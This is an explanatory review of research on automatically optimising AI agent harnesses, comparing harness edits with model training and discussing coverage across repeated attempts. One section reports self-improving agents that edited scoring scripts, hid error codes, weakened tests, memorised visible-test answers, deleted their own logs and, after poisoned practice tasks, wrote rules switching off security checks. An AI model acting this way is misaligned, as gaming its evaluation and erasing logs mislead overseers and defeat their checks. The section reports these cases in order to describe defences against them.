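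Weaker models may also make a harness worse if nothing checks their edits. Xu accepted every new version that ran without crashing, whether or not it scored higher. On held-out tasks from five benchmarks, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol ended about 5 points above the starting harness, roughly level with Claude Code and Codex, while GPT-5.6 Luna ended 9 points below it. Luna had added a form of compaction that deleted old messages, including users' requests. Its runs then grew longer because it kept searching for the missing information. Luna treated these searches as pointless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over the next three rounds. Comparing scores before accepting each edit would probably have prevented this.

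The advantage of strong models is less clear in a study cited by Shah and Kathrotia, in which mid-sized models proposed edits about as useful as those of frontier models. Those edits were to written instructions and skills, which are easier to change than a whole program. HarnessOpt-Bench also requires judging noisy results, which may be where the weaker models fall behind.

The agents mostly make the same few changes. All four of Xu's models added output limits, command timeouts and compaction within two rounds, and three added a check before finishing. None added subagents, skills or a memory system, although the prompt mentioned them as examples. Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from runs that had previously crashed or timed out. But more than half of GLM-5.3's gain came from runs that had previously finished with a wrong answer, so the benefit can go beyond preventing crashes and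 timeouts.

### Do the improved harnesses work with other models?

Harness changes made for one model often help others too, at least when they fix problems that many models share. In a mathematics test, Lee and colleagues used an automatic search to find a better way of retrieving solved examples for GPT-OSS-20B. They then tested the resulting harness on 200 new olympiad-level problems with that model and four others. All five improved, by an average of 4.7 points over having no examples. A standard keyword search for examples gave a 3.4-point gain, so the automatically found method added only 1.3 points.

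Shah and Kathrotia improved a harness for Gemini 3.8 Flash, then used it unchanged with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. On 40 held-out bug repairs, Flash went from 2 solved to 16 and Argon from 4 to 15. The original harness allowed only 12 rounds and filled them with uncompacted files, so almost any model would have benefited from the changes. The improved version kept the same limit but shortened old results and prevented a run from ending without a tested change. A written rule against finishing with an empty or untested change had not worked for Flash, which solved only one task with it.

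The optimiser rewrote another harness freely, without a validation step. With that harness, Flash solved 17 of the 40 tasks but Argon solved only 12. The two harnesses differed by three tasks with Argon, which is too few to show that the more cautious method transfers better.

Evo-Bench shows that its search procedure works with several models, but it doesn't show that a finished harness can move between them. Huang and colleagues report gains with three frozen models, but they appear to have repeated the search for each one. Even a search run for a specific model can have mixed effects. When Qwen3.7-Max optimised a harness for GLM-5.2, the overall score rose from 38.0 to 42.7, but the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9.

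### When the agent can influence its evaluator

An automatic search keeps any change that raises the score, including one that exploits a flaw in the grading. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits in which self-improving agents weakened test conditions, hid error codes or edited the scoring script when they had permission to write to those files. In another case, a search produced a program that stored the answers to the visible tests and failed every hidden one.

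The effects can outlast the search because accepted edits stay in the harness. Shah and Kathrotia describe an experiment in which researchers planted a few malicious practice tasks. In response, the agent wrote permanent rules that switched off security checks, such as verifying a website's identity, during later, harmless tasks. Agents can also delete their own logs, which makes such changes harder to discover.

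Telling the agent not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. A safer design keeps the evaluator and logs where the agent can't write to them and never gives a new harness more permissions than its predecessor. Ursekar and colleagues kept the final test tasks on a separate server and showed the optimising model only an average score for the validation tasks. Xu added the reference answers and grading tests to the environment only after the agent had finished, then scanned the trajectories for suspicious behaviour and found no confirmed cheating.

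Locking the evaluator can't make up for poor tests. If a test checks only that a file exists, a harness that always creates an empty file will pass it without modifying the evaluator. Hidden tests with different inputs can catch some of these shortcuts, as they did with the program that stored its answers.

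## Does a better harness make new tasks solvable?

A higher score in a new harness can come from elicitation (more frequent success on tasks the agent could already solve) or from expansion (success on tasks it couldn't solve before). The difference matters to a team that runs an agent many times and keeps the best result, and to any method that learns from successful runs, since it can't learn from a task with no successes. In the most direct tests so far, optimised harnesses mostly produced elicitation. Expansion also occurs, usually when the new harness gives the model information or working space it lacked.

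### Two agents and ten attempts

Suppose agent A always solves the same half of a set of tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt. After $k$ independent attempts, A's coverage is still 50%, while B's expected coverage is $1 - 0.7^k$.

| Attempts per task | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B | 30% | 51% | 83% | 97% |

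If B is a model in its old harness and A is the same model in a new one, the new harness raises the single-attempt score (pass@1) by 20 points, but the model can no longer solve half the tasks. A leaderboard that reports only pass@1 would show the higher score and not the lost tasks.

Real agents differ in the same way, though less sharply. *CWE-bench* (2026) has 250 tasks in which agents repair security weaknesses in software. In four attempts at each task, GPT-6 Astra solved 182 tasks at least once and 138 every time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 184 at least once but only 92 every time, and it was 6.6 points behind Astra on a single attempt. These results compare whole agents, so they don't isolate the effect of the harness.

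Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give a formal definition that also works for harnesses. An agent's capability boundary is the set of tasks it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. If $p_H(x)$ is the chance that a fixed model in harness $H$ solves task $x$, the boundary is

$$\mathcal{B}(H) = \{x : p_H(x) > 0\},$$

and a new harness brings expansion if $\mathcal{B}(H_{\text{new}})$ contains a task that $\mathcal{B}(H_{\text{old}})$ does not.

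Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because a model gives almost every possible next token some tiny probability, so nearly any short answer would eventually turn up. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, therefore count only outputs whose probability is above a threshold $\varepsilon$. For a team that can make 100 attempts, a sensible threshold for success is around 1%.

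### Can a loop and a memory compute anything?

In theory, a frozen model with an external memory can run any computer program. A model that accepts a limited amount of text and always gives the same output for the same input can't do this alone. It can't, for example, check whether brackets match in a text of unlimited length. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the limit by putting Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B in a simple loop:

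1. The harness fetches the current instruction, which is a prompt, from memory. It inserts the symbol stored at the current position on a "tape", a long row of zeros and ones.
2. The model outputs the symbol to write there, the direction to move, and the name of the next instruction.
3. The harness copies these into memory by simple pattern matching and repeats the cycle until the next instruction is "halt".

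The instructions simulate a universal Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can run any program written on its tape. This one has 15 states and two symbols, so only 29 different prompts can occur. Schuurmans ran all 29, and the model answered each correctly, so the simulation makes no errors however long it runs.

This is of little use in practice. The model only looks up rules in a small table, which a few lines of ordinary code could do faster. Someone still has to write the program that solves the task, and the proof gives no reason to think the model could. The memory must also be unlimited. Even the lookups were fragile. Some other models failed at them, and Schuurmans couldn't get reliable answers to "if, then, else" instructions.

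The pattern matching also performs part of the computation. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) removes it by appending each output of Gemini 1.5 Pro to one growing text, which the model reads through a moving window. The model applied all 2,027 rules of an equivalent machine correctly. The proof is cleaner, but the user still has to supply the program.

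The benefit of a tool is more concrete when tokens are limited. Lin and Xu point out that a loop over ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens as Python code, while checking each number in text would overflow any context window. They also compared Qwen3-8B without tools to a version that could run Python, giving each 256 attempts at each of 512 hard mathematics problems. Of all the problems, 15.4% were solved only by the Python version and 1.8% only by the version without tools. However, they had also trained the Python version by reinforcement learning, so the gain isn't due to the tool alone.

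### When a model can do each step but not the whole

A harness can also combine easy steps into a computation that the model couldn't carry out in one go. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) proves this for the problem of deciding whether any route leads from point $s$ to point $t$ in a graph of $N$ points joined by one-way arrows.

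With the harness, the model only has to determine whether there is an arrow from one given point to another. The harness starts at $s$ and queries the model about arrows from there to every other point. It then does the same from each newly reached point to the points not yet reached, until it finds no new points. The answer is yes if $t$ is among the points reached. This takes at most $N^2$ queries and memory proportional to $N$.

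Without the harness, a model receives the whole graph and has to answer the question itself. Gai and colleagues prove that no such model gets every graph right, under three assumptions:

- The model has a fixed number of layers, limited numerical precision, and a size that grows at most polynomially with the input.
- Its written reasoning is short, with a length at most proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.
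- $\mathsf{NL} \not\subseteq \mathsf{TC}^0$, a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. $\mathsf{NL}$ contains those that a machine can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess.

The proof first shows that such short reasoning adds no power. With an alphabet of $|\Sigma|$ symbols and at most $c\log_2 n$ steps, the number of possible reasoning texts is about

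$$|\Sigma|^{c \log_2 n} = n^{c \log_2 |\Sigma|},$$

which is polynomial in the input length $n$. A circuit can check all of them side by side while adding only two layers, so the model's answers stay within $\mathsf{TC}^0$. But simple circuits can turn every problem in $\mathsf{NL}$ into a question about routes in a graph. A model that always answered those questions correctly would put all of $\mathsf{NL}$ inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, against the third assumption.

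The limit on reasoning matters most in practice. A graph with 1,000 points has about a million possible arrows, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so the theorem covers reasoning of some small multiple of 20 tokens. Current models often write thousands, so the theorem doesn't rule out that a model of the same size could search the graph in its own reasoning.

In other experiments, Gai and colleagues trained one model to imitate another model and its harness. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, a search program guided by a tiny model with 680,000 weights solved 99% of ordinary puzzles. A second model of the same size, trained on records of those searches, stayed far behind regardless of how much data or training it received. Larger models narrowed the gap from 65 points to 13. Longer reasoning also helped, and on arithmetic problems with 20 steps, a model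 that had learned to write out at least 19 of them matched the harness.

A similar gap appeared in competition mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B solved about 31% of the problems alone and 43.6% in a harness that used 85 calls to write and merge solutions. A model of the same size trained on those transcripts levelled off near 36%, while one with 4 billion weights matched the harness. The larger model was probably better at mathematics to begin with, so this is weaker evidence than the puzzle results. None of these experiments measured coverage, so the 85-call harness may have solved only problems that Qwen3-1.7B would also have solved at least once in 85 separate attempts.

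### Optimised harnesses after 64 and 128 attempts

Kim and colleagues tested coverage directly in *Elicitation or Expansion?*. They optimised a model's harness using Meta-Harness, the automatic search described earlier, with Claude Opus 5 proposing the changes. They then compared the model in its original harness, the same model in the optimised harness, and a stronger reference model in the original harness.

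Three of the tests give the model a fixed input to classify or complete. The table shows success on one attempt, then coverage after 64 attempts.

| Test | GPT-OSS-20B, original harness | GPT-OSS-20B, optimised harness | GPT-OSS-120B, original harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from symptoms | 82.1% → 95.8% | 84.7% → 94.8% | 85.1% → 95.8% |
| LawBench (criminal charges) | 18.9% → 53.0% | 44.0% → 56.0% | 28.0% → 60.0% |
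| Ingredients of a chemical reaction | 6.3% → 28.0% | 9.6% → 32.0% | 16.9% → 35.0% |

On LawBench, the smaller model's 16.05-point lead disappeared by the 11th attempt, and after 64 attempts the model trailed by 4.00 points. The optimised harness raised the smaller model's single-attempt score by 25.14 points. Of those points, 21.02 came from 49 cases that the model had solved at least once in the original harness. With the optimised harness, the model solved seven cases it had never solved before and no longer solved four that it had solved before, a difference that chance could easily produce.

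Some gains and losses appear even on tasks unrelated to the training. Zhai and colleagues trained a model to use a search tool, then tested it on 100 unrelated mathematics problems. After 64 attempts, it had solved three problems that it couldn't solve before the training, but failed to solve three that it previously could.

The diagnosis test can't show expansion at 64 attempts, because it has only 22 possible answers and random guessing would find the right one about 95% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore compared the harnesses with guessing at four and eight attempts, where both did far better than guessing.

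The other two tests let the agent gather information as it goes. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article, and the stronger reference for Qwen3-8B was Qwen3-32B. In AppWorld, the stronger reference was the same GPT-OSS-120B model with more reasoning. Across all tasks, the optimised harnesses came close to the stronger references or beat them. But on the hard tasks, none of the selected harnesses beat its reference at any number of attempts up to 128.

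| Hard tasks solved within 128 attempts | Original harness | Optimised harnesses | Stronger reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 70.7% | 70.7–73.2% | 78.0% |
| AppWorld | 82.5% | 88.9–92.1% | 92.1% |

These percentages are based on small numbers of tasks, apparently 41 in HotpotQA and 63 in AppWorld. The best HotpotQA harness therefore solved one more hard question than the original and two fewer than the larger model. In AppWorld, the optimised harnesses solved four to six more hard tasks than the original. This suggests expansion, although at best they matched the stronger reference.

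Kim and colleagues then repeated the HotpotQA search with more hard questions among the practice tasks. The success rate on hard questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, close to the larger model's 59.5%, but coverage after 128 attempts stayed at 73.2%. In an earlier search, all 40 candidate harnesses had also stayed below the larger model on hard questions. Some of the rejected candidates covered more hard questions than the selected one, so choosing a harness by its average score can discard one with higher coverage.

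The pattern isn't universal. With an optimised harness, GPT-OSS-20B answered 89.0% of all HotpotQA questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 85.3% for GPT-OSS-120B in the original harness. Each test also used only a few models and three runs of the search.

### Where expansion occurs

The clearest case of expansion is a HotpotQA question that depends on who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original and optimised harnesses used the same search program, and both were limited to two searches. In the original, the second search only restated the question. It never retrieved the article on the producer, George Litto, in 128 runs, and the model answered that the text didn't mention a producer. In the optimised harness, the second search used a name found in the first. It retrieved the article in 125 of 128 runs, and the model answered correctly in 122.

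More attempts with the old procedure would have been a poor substitute, because the second search depends on the result of the first. Zhai and colleagues make the same point with the example of finding the nationality of a film's director. An agent that can search only once per run might find the director's name, but it can't then look the person up, and a fresh run starts without the name. A second search in the same run can let the agent find the nationality, but further searches may add nothing. When Kim and colleagues raised the limit from two searches to 12, along with the other limits, average coverage of HotpotQA stayed at about 87%.

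Letting an agent write its own tools can also make new tasks solvable. In one of the ARC-AGI-3 games that Wang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 11.8 in a fixed harness and 100 when it could write tools and skills. In two other games, it scored zero even when it could write them. Scores for a single game also vary for reasons that are hard to identify. On the game where GPT-5.6 Terra scored 100, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.6 in the fixed harness but 71.4 in plain Claude Code. A low score in one harness is therefore weak evidence that a model could not solve the game.

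A harness is less likely to make new tasks solvable when it only rearranges information the model already has, as in the three tests with fixed inputs. A strict grader can make the gains in such tests look larger than they are. In HotpotQA, an exact-match grader rejected "Marcy Playground was formed first" because it expected only the band's name. A harness that shortened such answers would turn many failures into successes without helping the model find any new facts. Kim and colleagues avoided this by using a more lenient grader.

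An optimised harness can also reduce coverage. When Kim and colleagues moved their optimised harness from the classification tests to three new datasets, its coverage after 64 attempts was 6 to 11 points below the original harness's. One cause was a rule that chose the prompt by the number and length of the possible labels. Each question in a banking dataset had exactly one correct label, but the rule chose a prompt that allowed several, which suits criminal charges. The model then gave two labels for a customer who needed a new card and lived in the United States, and the grader marked the answer wrong.

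Running several harnesses can also make more tasks solvable. *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (2026) used three harnesses on 2,929 tasks, and 759 were solved in at least one. Among media and signals tasks, 13.1% were solved in the best single harness and 22.3% in at least one of the three. The combined figure also includes more attempts, so different harnesses account for only part of the gain.

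### Why failures can't prove a task is out of reach

If an agent fails a task $n$ times in a row, its true success rate may still be above zero. The highest rate that would produce such a run of failures at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 128 failures, this is 2.3%. An agent with that success rate would have a 95% chance of solving the task at least once in the next 128 attempts. In the *Blow Out* example, the old harness might have found the article in up to 2.3% of runs. The new one found it in 98%, so the improvement is expansion for practical purposes, even if the old success rate wasn't exactly zero.

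When an agent gets only a few attempts at each task, a better harness can easily seem to make new tasks solvable. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks, and it never solved 83 of them. An agent that solves a task 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing it eight times in a row, so a later success on one of the 83 would be weak evidence that a harness had made that task newly solvable.

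One attempt per task isn't enough to separate two agents that have the same pass@1 but different coverage, however many tasks there are. If $p$ is the success rate on a randomly chosen task, pass@2 equals $2\,\mathbb{E}[p] - \mathbb{E}[p^2]$, and one attempt per task is enough to estimate the average $\mathbb{E}[p]$ but not $\mathbb{E}[p^2]$. Singh and Singh (2026) prove more generally, in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, that $n$ attempts per task determine pass@k only up to $k = n$.

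Researchers can still forecast results for larger $k$ by assuming a distribution of success rates. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) makes such forecasts from one to 100 attempts per task and checks them against results from 10,000 attempts. These forecasts depend heavily on the rarest successes. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Singh and Singh found that a standard forecast could understate the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85.

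Stronger evidence that a task is out of reach has to come from how the harness works. If a task calls for a file from the internet and the sandbox blocks all network access, the agent can't download the file no matter how many times it tries. But it might still guess the answer or solve the task another way.

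## What can training fix that a harness cannot?

A harness can stop an agent from repeating the same search until its budget runs out, but it is less clear what it can do for an agent that finishes on time with a bad answer. Tian and colleagues compared harness changes with training in the travel-planning study discussed earlier. Their harness search mostly removed loops and missing plans. Training removed some of these too, and in one of the two main models it also made poor plans much rarer.

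### Four kinds of failure

In DeepPlanning, the study's benchmark, an agent looks up flights, hotels, attractions and distances, then writes a plan for a multi-day trip. A program scores the plan from 0 to 1 against fixed constraints. Tian and colleagues made every decision about harnesses and training using 48 development tasks, and held out 72 others for the final measurements.

A run counts as healthy if its plan scores at least 0.5. Every other run gets the first of these labels that applies:

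- Unsupported claims: at least half of the plan's factual claims have no basis in anything the agent retrieved, or the agent finished with unresolved items.
- Harness friction: the harness itself got in the way, for example by blocking ten or more tool calls.
- Loss of control: the agent made the same call three or more times, used at least 90% of its steps, or ran until the harness stopped it.
- Poor plan: none of the above applies. The agent usually delivered a plan, but it scored below 0.5.

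Harness friction and loss of control are process failures, while a poor plan is a content failure. The loss-of-control label takes precedence, so an agent that loops gets that label even if it would also have written a poor plan. Removing loops can therefore reveal existing poor planning.

Tian and colleagues then had Kimi K3 propose harness edits for two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. The table gives the share of runs on the development tasks before and after the search.

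| Label | 4B, before | 4B, after | 9B, before | 9B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 14.3% | 31.8% | 26.7% | 40.6% |
| Unsupported claims | 8.6% | 3.1% | 5.2% | 17.7% |
| Harness friction | 2.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Loss of control | 64.1% | 37.0% | 38.9% | 16.7% |
| Poor plan | 9.9% | 28.1% | 27.1% | 25.0% |

Loops fell sharply for both models. Poor plans barely changed for the 9B model but nearly tripled for the 4B model, as more of its runs got far enough to produce a plan.

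This doesn't rule out a harness that reduces poor plans. The summary Kimi K3 received after each round didn't count how often the plans broke each constraint, so the search had incomplete information about the cause. In a later search for Gemma 4 12B, the summary opened with those counts and the harness still brought no measurable gain, but that was only one attempt.

### Why delivering more plans has a ceiling

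An undelivered plan scores zero, so the average score $S$ is the delivery rate $r$ multiplied by the average quality $\bar q$ of the delivered plans. On the development tasks, the harness search raised the 4B model's delivery rate from 0.59 to 0.88 and the average quality from 0.266 to 0.332:

$$0.59 \times 0.266 \approx 0.157, \qquad 0.88 \times 0.332 \approx 0.292.$$

If only delivery had improved, the score could never have passed 0.266, even with a plan for every task. The gain splits into two parts,

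$$\Delta S = \bar q\,\Delta r + r'\,\Delta \bar q \approx 0.266 \times 0.29 + 0.88 \times 0.066 \approx 0.077 + 0.058,$$

where $r'$ is the new delivery rate. Even the second part probably doesn't reflect better planning. On development tasks for which the model delivered a plan both with the full harness and with all its components removed, average quality differed by only 0.011. The higher average seems to come mostly from a change in which tasks produce a plan. With quality at 0.332, perfect delivery would add only another 0.04.

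For a weaker model, a drop in quality can cancel out the gain from delivering more plans. The share of plans MiniCPM5-2B delivered rose from 61% to 71%, but average quality fell from 0.173 to 0.156, so the score hardly changed (0.106 to 0.110).

The 9B model already delivered 97% of its plans, so nearly all its gain came from quality, which rose from 0.309 to 0.392. Every edit the search accepted for this model changed a file of written lessons on topics such as plan format and checking hotel locations. A harness can therefore improve content to some extent, so the distinction between process and content is not sharp. The much stronger Kimi K3 also gained mainly in quality when it ran in one of the improved harnesses, and its held-out score rose from 0.402 to 0.451.

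### Training on an agent's best runs

For the training, Tian and colleagues ran each model in its improved harness on the development tasks and kept up to three of the best trajectories per task, 82 in total for the 4B model and 98 for the 9B model. They then trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed, to imitate the model's own outputs in those trajectories. These are the scores on the 72 held-out tasks:

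| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, no training | 0.164 | 0.323 |
| Improved harness | 0.297 | 0.442 |
| Training, original harness | 0.290 | 0.454 |
| Improved harness and training | 0.379 | 0.449 |

Most of these scores average four runs, and single runs of the same agent have a standard deviation of 0.023. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of $0.023 \times \sqrt{2/4} \approx 0.016$. Tian and colleagues treat differences below 0.035, about twice that, as noise. This threshold accounts for variation between runs but not for variation from the choice of the 72 test tasks.

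For the 9B model, the three improved scores are within 0.012 of each other, so training and the harness were substitutes. For the 4B model, their gains partly added up. If the gains had been independent, the combined score would have been about 0.42 instead of 0.379. The size of the combined gain is somewhat uncertain, because the 0.297 comes from two runs on an earlier night, and an unchanged agent's score can drift by up to 0.05 between nights.

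The two adapters fixed different failures. In the original harness, the 4B adapter fixed much the same failures as the harness search. Delivery rose from 55% to 78% and loss of control fell from 65% of held-out runs to 45%, but poor plans did not decline. The 9B adapter cut poor plans from 28% to under 5%, and healthy runs rose from 28% to 53%. This is the study's clearest example of training fixing a failure that its harness search did not. In the improved harness, the 9B adapter again cut poor plans, but the score did not rise because more plans contained unsupported claims.

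As a control, the researchers trained a placebo adapter for the 9B model on the same trajectories, but shuffled the model's outputs so that they no longer matched their prompts. Its held-out score was 0.152, compared with 0.379 for the untrained model and 0.426 for the real adapter on the same night. The gain therefore depends on what the trajectories contain, not merely on extra training. This control doesn't test whether the improved harness was needed to produce good training material. Training on good trajectories from the original harness would be a better test.

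### Where training added nothing

Tian and colleagues propose working on the harness when most failures are process failures, and training the model when the agent delivers nearly everything but the content is poor. Gemma 4 12B fits the second case, since it delivered 98% of its plans and 40% of its runs ended in a poor one. Training an adapter raised its held-out score by 0.018, and training all the weights lowered it by 0.003, but both changes were within noise. The rule correctly predicted that the harness would add little for this model, but these results don't support its prediction that training would help.

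Training also did not measurably improve the 9B model on WebArena-Lite, a set of web-navigation tasks. The harness search raised the model's score on 117 unseen tasks from 0.256 to 0.344, mostly through one edit that kept the last two web pages in the prompt instead of one. Models trained on 157 successful trajectories scored 0.216 and 0.231 in the original harness, and 0.327 and 0.331 in the improved one. Each of these scores differs from the untrained model's score in the same harness by less than the benchmark's noise threshold of 0.064.

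The suggested explanation is that training can reproduce a gain that comes from changing what the model writes, such as a better planning habit, but not one that comes from changing what is in its prompt, because a trained model still can't read a page that is missing. This makes sense, but it doesn't explain why training also failed when both pages were in the prompt. The 157 trajectories came from only 35 tasks and may just have been poor training material.

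The evidence on training comes from models with 4 to 12 billion weights and two benchmarks. Tian and colleagues also searched for better harnesses for three other small models, without training them. These models' plans initially scored only 0.13 to 0.17, and none of the three improved, so a model apparently has to plan reasonably well before a better harness helps. The study doesn't compare either method with using the same budget for repeated attempts.

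### Rewriting prompts or reinforcement learning?

A harness search can also learn from far fewer runs than training needs. The best-known evidence is *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which compares a method for rewriting prompts with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO runs each task several times, compares each run's reward with the group's average, and adjusts the model's weights to make the outputs of above-average runs more likely.

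GEPA leaves the weights alone and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a prompt from a pool, favouring prompts that do best on many of the validation tasks.
2. It runs the agent with that prompt on a few practice tasks.
3. A model reads the trajectories, the scores and any feedback, such as error messages, and rewrites the prompt.
4. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, GEPA tests it on the validation tasks and adds it to the pool.

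Under the selection rule, any prompt that is best on at least one task can become the next starting point, unless another prompt matches or beats it on every task. A useful idea can therefore survive in a prompt with a low average score. Agrawal and colleagues tested both methods with Qwen3 8B, giving GRPO 24,000 runs on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Start | GRPO | GEPA | Runs used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
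| HotpotQA (questions across articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

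On average, GEPA used about a sixth as many runs as GRPO. The headline figure of 35 times fewer comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. GEPA can work with fewer runs because its rewriting model can read text showing what went wrong in a failed run, while GRPO gets only a single low number from it.

The largest gains came where the agent lacked an instruction. GEPA's prompt for HotpotQA includes an instruction to aim the second search at something the first one didn't cover, which is the same fix that solved the *Blow Out* question. GRPO did better on AIME, where an instruction is less likely to supply the missing skill, although its six-point lead is only about two of the 30 problems. Unlike an adapter, a prompt can also be moved to a different model. Prompts written for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average from 53.0 to 62.0.

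GRPO may have been a weak baseline. It gained only one point on HotpotQA, and Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of runs. The result is good evidence that rewriting prompts works better than GRPO when runs are limited, but not that it would beat longer training.

Work from 2026 has found limits to GEPA itself:

- With a budget of 250 calls, 15 of 21 GEPA runs in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) returned the five-word starting prompt unchanged. With 1,000 calls, only 5% did.
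- On Terminal-Bench 2.0, *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 195 and filled up with lessons about individual practice tasks. It did harm on new ones.
- In *p1* (2026), GEPA did well on IFBench but barely improved on the base model in competition mathematics, where it had gained almost five points in the original study.

These results concern how reliable prompt rewriting is and do not show how it compares with stronger training. *HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026) reports better results than GEPA with the same number of runs. Its method checks each new prompt for tasks it breaks as well as tasks it fixes.

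### Changing the harness and the weights together

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), co-written by GEPA's lead author, combines the two approaches by having GEPA rewrite the prompts after every six steps of reinforcement learning. The two alternate because the best harness and the best weights depend on each other. *Co-Harness* (2026) describes a cycle in which a better harness yields cleaner trajectories for training, and the trained model then runs into harness problems that a weaker model never reached.

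*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured what training and harness search each add. During a training phase, the small Qwen model attempts each task eight times and learns to imitate its correct attempts. During a harness phase, Claude Opus 4.7 uses Meta-Harness to search for a better harness. The table gives average success rates.

| What changed | Search questions | Mathematics | Chess puzzles |
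|---|---|---|---|
| Harness only | 38.3% | 0.4% | 19.8% |
| Weights only | 38.3% | 15.4% | 22.2% |
| Prompts and weights | 35.3% | 17.9% | 25.7% |
| Harness and weights (WHALE) | 48.3% | 24.8% | 29.8% |

Searching for a better harness worked as well as training on the search questions, with about 6% as many runs. The better harness raised the share of runs that retrieved a document containing the answer from 27% to 61%, while training did more to help the model pick the answer out of that document. The starting harness left a lot of room for improvement because it returned a single short passage and allowed only two turns.

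In mathematics, the model reached the length limit in 96% of its responses and rarely reached an answer. The search tried length caps, turn limits and a step for recovering the answer, but none of them fixed this apparent process failure. Training cut the share of responses at the limit to 31%. Whether a harness can fix a process failure therefore also depends on whether the model can respond to the fix.

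Training also made the harness search more productive. After one short training phase, 4,608 runs of harness search raised the share of mathematics responses with a readable answer by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points from ten times as many runs without training.

Alternating short phases of training and harness search worked better than one long phase of each. When Kim, Lee and colleagues trained the model fully and then searched for a harness, they reached 43.0% on the search questions and 15.6% in mathematics, well below WHALE's scores. The long training phase had probably fitted the model too closely to the starting harness. All these scores are somewhat too high, because the researchers reported each method's best result on the test tasks. The mathematics test also had only 60 problems.

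*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, and let Claude Sonnet 4.6 decide when to switch from editing the harness to training the model. In all three tasks, Claude switched once the harness had stopped improving.

| Task | Start | Improved harness | Harness and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges (LawBench) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Speed of graphics-card code (higher is better) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
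| Cleaning gene data (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The second task is the most striking because harness edits made the code only 1.14 times as fast, while training made it 14 times as fast. But SIA has no training-only version, and training always came after the harness edits and used extra computation. The LawBench result is also weaker than it looks, since Hebbar and colleagues describe running the scripts that earned the training reward on the test cases themselves.

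On the gene data, the gain from training came from two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers of at least zero. A programmer could have added those lines to the harness, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a harness can't produce this gain just because the search didn't find it.

Some systems use the same training to make models better at editing harnesses. *JoMoHa* (2026) trains one model to write the harness and another to work in it. Training both gave 97.0% success, compared with 89.5% for training only the worker and 80.5% for training only the harness writer. In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one Qwen3-8B model does both jobs and can also repair its own local evaluator.

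The local evaluator scores the model's work during training, and Luo and colleagues accept a repair to it only if its scores move closer to those of an outside evaluator that the model can't edit. In a circle-packing task, the first version of the local evaluator didn't check for overlapping circles, and it gave 35.5 to a solution that should have scored 0. After two repairs to the evaluator, the model matched the best known result.

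### Knowledge and consistency

*Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests all four combinations of old and new harness with old and new weights. The agent, Gemma 4 12B, handles customer-service conversations under a written policy. The same model diagnoses failed conversations and adds rules to the harness, and then GRPO trains the weights. Neither step uses the benchmark's own tasks.

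| Version | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 72.6% | 56.0% |
| New rules only | 77.4% | 68.5% |
| New weights only | 78.3% | 62.5% |
| Both | 85.1% | 75.5% |

The rules helped more on tasks that the agent had failed in all four initial attempts. In the airline tests, it later solved these tasks 27% of the time with the rules alone and 5% of the time with the new weights alone. Training did more to make the agent reliable on tasks it could already solve. On airline tasks that it had solved in all four initial attempts, it succeeded 99% of the time with the new weights and 93% with the rules.

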